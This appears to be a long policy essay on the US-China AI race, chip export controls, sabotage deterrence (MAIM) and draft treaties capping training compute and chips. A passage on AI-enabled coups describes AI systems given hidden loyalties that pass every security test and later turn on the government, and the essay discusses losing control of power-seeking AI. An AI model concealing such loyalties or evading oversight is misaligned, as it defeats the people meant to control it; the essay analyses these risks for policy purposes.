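An AI system able to defeat the Chinese military would also be a mortal threat to Americans if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of the country, including the elected government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a stag hunt. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 to each side and a mutual race a value of 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect. But the numbers are illustrative, and the 79% from the other model shows how much the result depends on them.

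A government might knowingly take a terrible risk because it fears what a rival will do if it holds back. Suppose US leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think both outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would change their decision.

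The argument works best against people who hold both premises. Someone who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence can support chip controls without accepting that the controls invite war. Most US politicians want a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence. Beijing may still struggle to tell the two apart, since the same chips and companies would serve either purpose.

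Rendall and colleagues (2026) name three risks of an AI race: the United States could lose it, the rivals could go to war, and humanity could lose control of AI. Their account of war depends less on one side being close to total victory. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis, each believing it was the stronger. Competition could also lead a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. They acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack preventively but also careless about losing control of AI.

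That third risk is new to arms races. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They argue that a race would take time and people away from safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

Even without a treaty, a country that discovers how to keep advanced AI under control could give the method to its rivals, because their accidents would endanger it too. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share safely, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army.

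### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If both sides expected this, they argued, neither would try to build it. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

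The responses would escalate from secret interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and possibly wider hostilities. To make the standoff safer, governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because it relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as:

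**prize needed = (cost of attacking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success**

Suppose a state loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if the attack fails and its target retaliates. With a 50% chance of success, it needs a prize of at least 102 units to justify attacking. With a 10% chance, it needs 910. By contrast, the state that loses an AI race could not retaliate in this model and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI, so it has a strong reason to act early. But this assumes that the winner would dominate completely, and the loser's surviving nuclear forces might prevent that.

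The most basic objection to MAIM is that neither side can see well enough what the other is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that the United States might attack China over chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new algorithm that mattered more than the chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior US officials in 2025 even though they were watching China's AI industry. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If one large project in twenty were a real bid for superintelligence, and analysts caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

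The proposed red line is also hard to use. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this point comes very late and that developers approach it gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because governments would threaten sabotage to win inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threats.

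*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most forecasts give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. It adds that deterrence can work without precise limits, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. This is a fair point about ambiguity, but a government might not notice that a company abroad had automated its research, whereas it would notice if its power grid failed.

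Sabotage may also do too little damage. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and in the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Analysts at RAND note that a government that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it has little reason to back down. MIRI fears that states would then threaten other targets to make deterrence work, which would bring them closer to war.

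Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful, because the developer has to spend money on protection and the attacks show how seriously its rival takes the matter. They could also point out that AI leads are short, so a seven-month delay would cancel the lead that a tenfold advantage in compute gives at recent rates of progress. But the leader could sabotage its rival too, and the side with fewer spare chips would probably find it harder to recover.

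Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who worry about escalation blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Agreed warnings and inspections should make panic less likely than in a race without them. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim might not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on the victim doing either, since the purpose of an attack is to stop the project. A victim that does not know who attacked it could still retaliate against the wrong country.

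MAIM therefore seems more convincing as a warning about how states might behave than as a stable way to prevent a race. Two RAND proposals try to reduce the incentive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which a rival can observe long before anyone automates AI research.

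### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Much of the case for hurrying assumes that China is already trying to reach superintelligence first. Some Chinese companies have that ambition, but this does not show that their government has adopted the same goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and the American Enterprise Institute cited the plan as a reason to reject a moratorium. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, but leadership can mean successful products, exports and factories.

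Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which would be strange if China were trying to keep a decisive technology from the United States. The State Council's AI Plus programme, launched in August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services.

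Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s is stronger evidence of how long it expects the race to last, because it meant giving up computing power. A government that expected the race to end within two or three years would probably have taken all 600,000. Refusing them makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which depending on US suppliers is more dangerous than having fewer chips now. It may also have wanted to protect Huawei's customer base, or have been bargaining for better chips.

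This evidence is limited because a secret state project could exist alongside open commercial ones, and China's shortage of chips would make even a determined effort look modest from outside. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad and buy smuggled chips, but they would do this even if they were only competing for customers.

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and companies associated with the United States. The claim could still be true, but some of those companies gain from lighter regulation and larger government contracts. The US government has also acted inconsistently with the claim by approving H200 sales to China, which it would hardly have done if it were convinced that it was in such a race. On the public evidence, China wants to stay near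 the frontier and stop depending on American suppliers, and has not started a national crash programme to build superintelligence. Chinese leaders could change their minds, and would have more reason to if they became convinced that the United States was trying to build it first.

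## Who gains power when few states control the chips

Because the United States and its partners supply nearly all advanced AI chips, export controls give the US government power over dozens of countries that are not its rivals. A mutual agreement would give similar power to whoever ran it. Either method could also give a few officials or company leaders power over their fellow citizens.

### The price of a licence

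In May 2025 the Trump administration signed deals to give Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) more US chips. That November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies in those countries. The UAE accepted security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical analysis from Shanghai.

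In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) counted Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5 H100s, which makes the approved chips equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. They thought Gulf companies would be on track for frontier-scale data centres only with the equivalent of more than about 400,000. They also listed other concessions Washington could seek, including an end to joint military exercises with China, limits on Gulf investment in Chinese chipmakers and support for US positions at the United Nations. They warned against trading chips for investment promises, which often include projects already under way.

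The main way to enforce such terms is to threaten to refuse future licences, because AI chips last only three to five years and then need replacing. If a country bought the same amount of compute every year and its chips lasted four years, it would lose a quarter of its capacity one year after a cut-off and half after two. Because a cut-off takes effect slowly, a country with a large new stock could ignore the threat for a while.

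In early 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security considered applying similar terms worldwide. According to Fudan University, the leaked draft gave buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips a simplified procedure and required larger buyers to get approval before applying for a licence. For more than 200,000 chips, it required security guarantees from the host government and "matching investment" in American AI from the buyer. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said such a rule could limit the spread of the technology, but that its global scope raised concerns that Washington wanted leverage over its allies. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March.

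Three days later the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which offers foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications. Groups of companies led by US firms propose the packages, and the commerce secretary chooses among them after consulting other departments. Buyers have fewer decisions to make, but may later find it hard to replace one American component without replacing the others.

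Fudan University argues that Washington is making itself the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure and that other countries must choose between digital sovereignty and advanced chips. This fairly describes the leaked draft, which never took effect. Beijing sought the same kind of power with its suspended rare-earth rules.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In December 2025 the United States and six partners founded Pax Silica, a group that cooperates on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, called it a "two-way street" in an interview for Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), and cited a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama. Its declaration is non-binding and contains no new chip policy, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.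 Bean defends the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but acknowledges critics' objections that it is US-centred and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

In November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the others as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, and the Netherlands, which has the only maker of EUV machines, are not on the list. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

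Signing the declarations doesn't exempt a country from US controls. Singapore signed both, yet the November 2026 rule names it among five countries with a high risk of smuggling, so most buyers there now need a licence.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body whose stated purpose is international cooperation on AI and its governance. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Vietnam, Iran and three other countries signed two weeks later. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

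Places on training courses and free Chinese models are useful to a country with few engineers and little money, but they don't supply chips. Huawei cannot meet demand even inside China, so members that want large data centres will mostly still need American chips.

### What other governments want

At an AI conference in Shanghai, the day after the founders of a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation signed, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Governments' decisions are better evidence than conference speeches of what they will give up for that seat. The UAE agreed to give up Huawei equipment in exchange for chips. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026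 to get more secure supplies and new business opportunities, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Indonesia and Brazil helped found the Chinese-led organisation even though both depend on American chips.

These choices suggest that most governments care most about a reliable supply of compute, then about influence over the rules, and would rather not commit to one side. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend that Washington keep the ability to cut off chips if a partner breaks its promises, but concede that foreign governments will want to avoid this.

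Competition between the United States and China gives countries that buy chips from them some bargaining power, since each buyer can hint that it will turn to the other supplier. Buyers would lose that power if the United States and China agreed to cap their own chips and supply nobody outside the agreement.

### Control inside the leading country

The US government already influences which AI models companies can release. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes what amounts to a secret licensing system. The administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. There may have been good safety reasons for this, but if the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell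 whether officials are using them to reward or punish particular companies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much worse possibility. Anyone planning a coup has so far needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Political or military leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obey only the leaders. The head of an AI project could also give military robots a hidden loyalty, so that they pass every security test and later turn against the government. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and gradually gain power by using it to hack, design weapons and persuade people.

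Chips matter most in that last case. By one estimate, a single leading developer's compute could eventually run enough AI to do the work of millions of expert researchers, so whoever controlled it might have a larger skilled workforce than any government department. This assumes AI far more capable than today's, and replacing soldiers would also require robots that armies would take years to build and adopt. Davidson and his co-authors recommend independent checks for hidden loyalties, wider access to the best models, and several suppliers for the government's most important AI systems.

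That last recommendation conflicts with proposals to merge the leading Western companies into one national or allied project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines the idea. A merger would end the race between those companies, and the government could better protect the project from theft. The merger would also pool the companies' chips. If five equally large developers merged and effective compute grew fiftyfold a year, the lag formula implies that their lead over China would grow by about five months (ln 5 ÷ ln 50 ≈ 0.41 years), which they could spend on safety.

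Some supporters add that each separate project is another chance for something to go badly wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The real figure would probably be lower, because projects that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together. But having more projects also creates more chances to find and share a good safety method.

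Forethought doubts that merging AI companies would slow the race with China. China might respond by merging its own, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. It would also be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified as the way to beat China, however large its lead.

The larger worry is that merging Western AI projects into one would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses, and no commercial pressure to let the public use its best systems. It would also work closely with one president. The government could let other companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But it could later drop these rules much more easily than it could recreate the lost competitors. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good,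 though it calls this very uncertain.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a public-private project shared by the United States and its allies, because he thinks it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or company. But votes in the project would not be enough to protect the allies if most of the chips were on American soil, because a US government could take them over whatever the project's charter said. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme outcome, in which the first successful project gradually becomes a world government in practice because nobody else can match it. That would require a very large intelligence explosion.

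### Who would run an agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt progress towards superintelligence, puts an Executive Council in charge. The United States and China would be its first members, because no agreement can work without them and a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. A technical body would handle the details. In an emergency, it could immediately tighten the limits on training, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the Council objected.

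The draft agreement would make two governments the gatekeepers for everyone else. States that stayed out could not buy advanced chips or the machines to make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy its hardware. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, defends these terms by arguing that one reckless project anywhere could kill everyone. Governments that share this fear may accept the terms, but others will see them as a way for the two leading AI powers to protect their position.

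The proposal also offers incentives to join, including access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and funding for part of poorer countries' costs. The Council could admit more members, and under the draft these are expected to include states with particular leverage over AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have a strong claim to membership because the agreement would need their factories and machines. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer, and existing members would have little reason to dilute their own power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the same five nuclear-weapon states as in 1968.

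Another objection is surveillance. Inspectors would watch how members use their chips, and governments would monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do frontier AI research. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. They propose narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its owners. Otherwise the surveillance would still be harmful, with much less benefit to justify it.

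Export controls bring surveillance too. Sellers already have to investigate their customers, and bills in the US Congress would require chips to report their location.

One power might also capture the technical body, or both might agree to ignore the rules. Chips that run only with the approval of several parties would stop either power from acting alone, but the two could still act together unless a third party's approval was also required. Each additional party whose approval is required could also block legitimate work.

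An expiry date would force the Council to seek fresh consent, but the draft has none. The agreement is meant to last until conditions are safe, for example until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and there is a consensus that their methods work. The Council would presumably judge this, and it would lose its power by deciding that conditions were safe. With a fixed date, though, each side might secretly prepare to race once the limits ended. A fixed date also would not guarantee that the agreement ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

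Belfield's alternative relies more on published standards. An international AI agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. A small state could then qualify by meeting the standard, without offering investment or political favours. But he expected the agency to grow out of a network of AI safety institutes that the United States and its allies had set up without China, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept its certification. In a September 2026 post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for talks, Chinese state television demanded that Washington first prove any rules would bind American companies equally.

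### Switching off, appealing and leaving

| | US export controls | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch chips off? | Washington can refuse replacements, but chips already abroad keep running | Inspectors have access to members' chips, and members can disable those of a state that is building superintelligence |
| Who can appeal? | An exporter can appeal within the Commerce Department, while a foreign government has to negotiate | The Council can overrule the technical body's emergency changes, but most states would have no seat on it |
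| Who can leave? | A buyer can turn to Chinese chips, but they are scarce and Washington says that using Huawei's Ascend chips violates its rules | A member can withdraw over 12 months if it helps to neutralise its large clusters, and remains a target if it then races |

A third country can escape US controls more easily than it could escape this treaty. It can buy chips from China, rent compute or wait for a new administration, and the US has changed its policy several times since 2022. A treaty that the US and China both enforced would close most of those routes. But it would also bind the US and China, which export controls do not, and states could negotiate its terms before signing. The best time for smaller states to demand council seats and a right of appeal is therefore before the treaty takes effect, while the two powers still need Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory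 to make it work.

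## What a mutual hardware agreement would limit

Chinese state television has demanded that any AI rules bind American companies equally. That is hard to achieve because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so a rule with the same wording for both sides can burden one far more than the other. Negotiators setting mutual limits on chips would first have to decide which quantity to make equal.

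### Four kinds of equality

Suppose the leader has 8 units of compute and the follower has 1:

| Rule | Leader afterwards | Follower afterwards | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on both stocks | 8 | 1 | Further growth | Further growth, and with it the chance to catch up |
| Equal cut of 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 4 units | 0.5 units |
| Equal ceiling of 2 | 2 | Up to 2 | 6 units and its lead | Growth beyond 2 |
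| Equal cap on training runs | 8 | 1 | Runs above the cap | Runs above the cap, if it could have managed any |

A freeze keeps the ratio at 8 to 1, but its effect on each side depends on what that side would otherwise have built. If the leader would have doubled its stock and the follower would have quadrupled its own, the leader loses half of its future compute and the follower loses three-quarters. If the leader was going to grow faster, the freeze favours the follower. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to trail far behind Nvidia's, so China would do better under an early freeze than in an open race, though Beijing may be more optimistic about its chip industry than Epoch AI is.

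The freeze would have to apply to compute rather than to the number of chips. Nvidia's best chips have doubled in speed every 1.43 years, so an owner who replaced each chip after four years would end up with about seven times the compute (2^(4/1.43) ≈ 7).

Suppose the leading country has eight times as many AI chips as the follower. If both cut their stocks by the same percentage, the leader destroys eight times as many chips and still has eight times as many left. An equal ceiling would remove the lead. If the ceiling were twice the follower's current stock, the leader would have to scrap three-quarters of its chips, while the follower could double its stock. The leader would probably accept such a ceiling only if it was very afraid of losing control of AI or expected to lose its lead anyway.

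A cap on training runs restrains the leader first, since the follower may not have enough chips to exceed it. But the leader keeps eight times the follower's compute for serving customers and running experiments. It also has an advantage in a breakout, where one side leaves the agreement or secretly breaks it to get ahead before others can respond. A forbidden run that took the follower eight months would take the leader one month, so the follower needs much earlier warning of cheating.

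### A naval treaty and an atomic plan

Weaker powers have sometimes accepted unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for limits below what countries already have.

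Japan settled for three-fifths of the American total because it could not afford to match American shipbuilding. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific. Two chip powers that start at a ratio of 8 to 1 might likewise settle on 3 to 1, with some other benefit for the follower, such as access to the leader's models.

The naval treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies began competing to build them. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. A chip agreement could fail in similar ways. It would also be harder to check, because a battleship takes years to build and is difficult to hide, while factories make millions of AI chips a year.

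The Baruch Plan failed even though it would eventually have put every country under the same terms. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity and inspect every country, and that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

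The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. A chip agreement could reduce this problem by dividing the exchange into small steps, so that neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. For example, the leader could go from 8 units to a ceiling of 2 by scrapping 2 units after each of three rounds of inspections on the follower's territory. But the leader would still know how to build the most advanced AI, just as American physicists would still have known how to build a bomb.

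### The MIRI draft: limits on training

The draft that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 relies mainly on an equal cap on training runs. The last column of the table gives the time that 16 H100s would need, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed:

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
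| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | One week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with some exemptions | More than two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to modify a model that predates the agreement | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The draft agreement would ban training runs far smaller than current ones. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and even DeepSeek-V3, known for its low cost, took three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

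For a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if its abilities worried them. They could also grant exemptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, even for runs above the ban threshold.

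People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall every copy. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from developing these models into much stronger ones.

### The MIRI draft: chips and research

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would have 120 days to find and move their clusters, and would then update their declarations every 90 days.

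The two limits work together, since someone with 16 hidden H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of training. Ten such clusters training jointly could reach it in about ten weeks if they lost no efficiency, so the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

The draft sets no ceiling on a country's total compute, although the agreement's Executive Council could limit yearly chip production. The United States would therefore keep its lead in hardware, and both powers could break out of the agreement quickly. At 40% of peak speed, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 19 minutes and match Grok 4's entire training run in six and a half days. Huawei's Horinger data centre would need about four hours to pass the limit and three months to match Grok 4. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They write that if members destroyed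 their chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

Research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train would be supervised or banned, as would work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Specialised work, for example on drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Officials would decide where the boundary lay, which could be very difficult because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

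### Penalties, withdrawal and staged entry

Each member would set its own penalties for banned research, but they would have to be severe enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

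But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself, or even a surprise inspection of its own sites. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence of another member's violation act alone against it, using force as a last resort. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore depend on much the same threat of sabotage as Hendrycks's deterrence plan.

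The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Under the draft, a country may leave only if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and a great power in that position seems unlikely to surrender its chip industry. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters.

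They don't expect countries to accept all this at once. In their outline, the United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. The two countries would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their data centres and warn each other before large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after negotiating the terms and testing the checks together. This order avoids the main fault of the Baruch Plan, because both sides reveal something at each stage before either gives up much. But it could take years, while AI kept improving.

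### What the draft would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the US technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They think the agreement is worth these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would weigh the drawbacks very differently.

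Some people who share the fears of Scher and colleagues would rather let AI advance slowly under supervision than halt it, because stronger models could help with safety research and would give researchers better systems to study. They also doubt that an agreement could hold for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI might be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems, or might not be trustworthy enough to try. The disagreement is largely about whether AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use.

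The draft is also partly out of date. It said in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer, so officials could concentrate on stopping new training. A year later, Anthropic's models were completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. The draft would let companies keep running such models but not use them for banned research. To enforce that ban, officials would have to find out what the models were working on, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a large training run is under way.

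### Chips in exchange for inspection

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let only certified countries import the best AI chips, but it would not cap how many a member may own. Suppliers would first record the owner of every such chip, starting with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits and security features inside the chips would follow, and finally a ban on large sales to uncertified countries. Most of the electronics trade would be unaffected, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a top AI chip.

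If the leader started with eight times as many chips as the follower, it would keep them all and accept safety rules for its largest training runs. The follower could buy more chips if it adopted the same rules. The leader would give up much less than under the MIRI draft, but the agreement would also slow AI much less.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling, divide countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not, and perhaps antagonise China. Belfield answers that US export controls already do these things, whereas the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. That offer has since lost some of its value, because the US now licenses H200 sales to China without asking for a national inspection system, and China has turned most of the chips away.

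*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) also starts from an American lead in AI, and argues that the United States and its democratic allies could use their lead to advance security and prosperity around the world. The title comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, in which he used the US lead in nuclear technology to commit to promoting its peaceful uses and reducing its dangers.

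The nuclear precedent is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, despite having promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. AI chips would be at least as easy to misuse, because a chip that runs a medical model can also help train a general-purpose one.

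An agreement can also subject one country to more checks than the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a scenario in which a US company builds AI able to do almost all remote work while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence and threatens war. The two governments then agree to let China verify that US development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because most of the chips are there. China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains.

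This story is hypothetical, but any rule that covers every large cluster would create the same imbalance. Inspectors would have to watch far more hardware in the United States than in China. American negotiators might call that unfair, and Chinese negotiators could reply that the country with the most chips poses the greatest risk.

### Why a fixed FLOP limit weakens

A fixed FLOP limit weakens as algorithms improve, and the lag formula shows how quickly. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the MIRI limit, so if training became three times as efficient each year, a legal run could match it after ln 500 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years. Faster gains would shorten this:

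| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 |
| 10× | 2.7 |
| 16× | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.5 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study. The higher figures are later estimates by an Epoch AI researcher and MIRI. All of them are for progress when companies are free to look for better methods, so progress should be slower if governments restrict that research.

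To stop the most capable legal model from improving, officials would have to lower the limits as fast as efficiency rose. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would shrink to fewer than two within two years (16 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.8). Eventually officials would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Another reason is the possibility of sudden breakthroughs. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2.

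### Limits on what AI can do

An agreement could instead limit AI's capabilities, regardless of how developers achieve them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on a series of limits and would need safeguards in place before passing each one.

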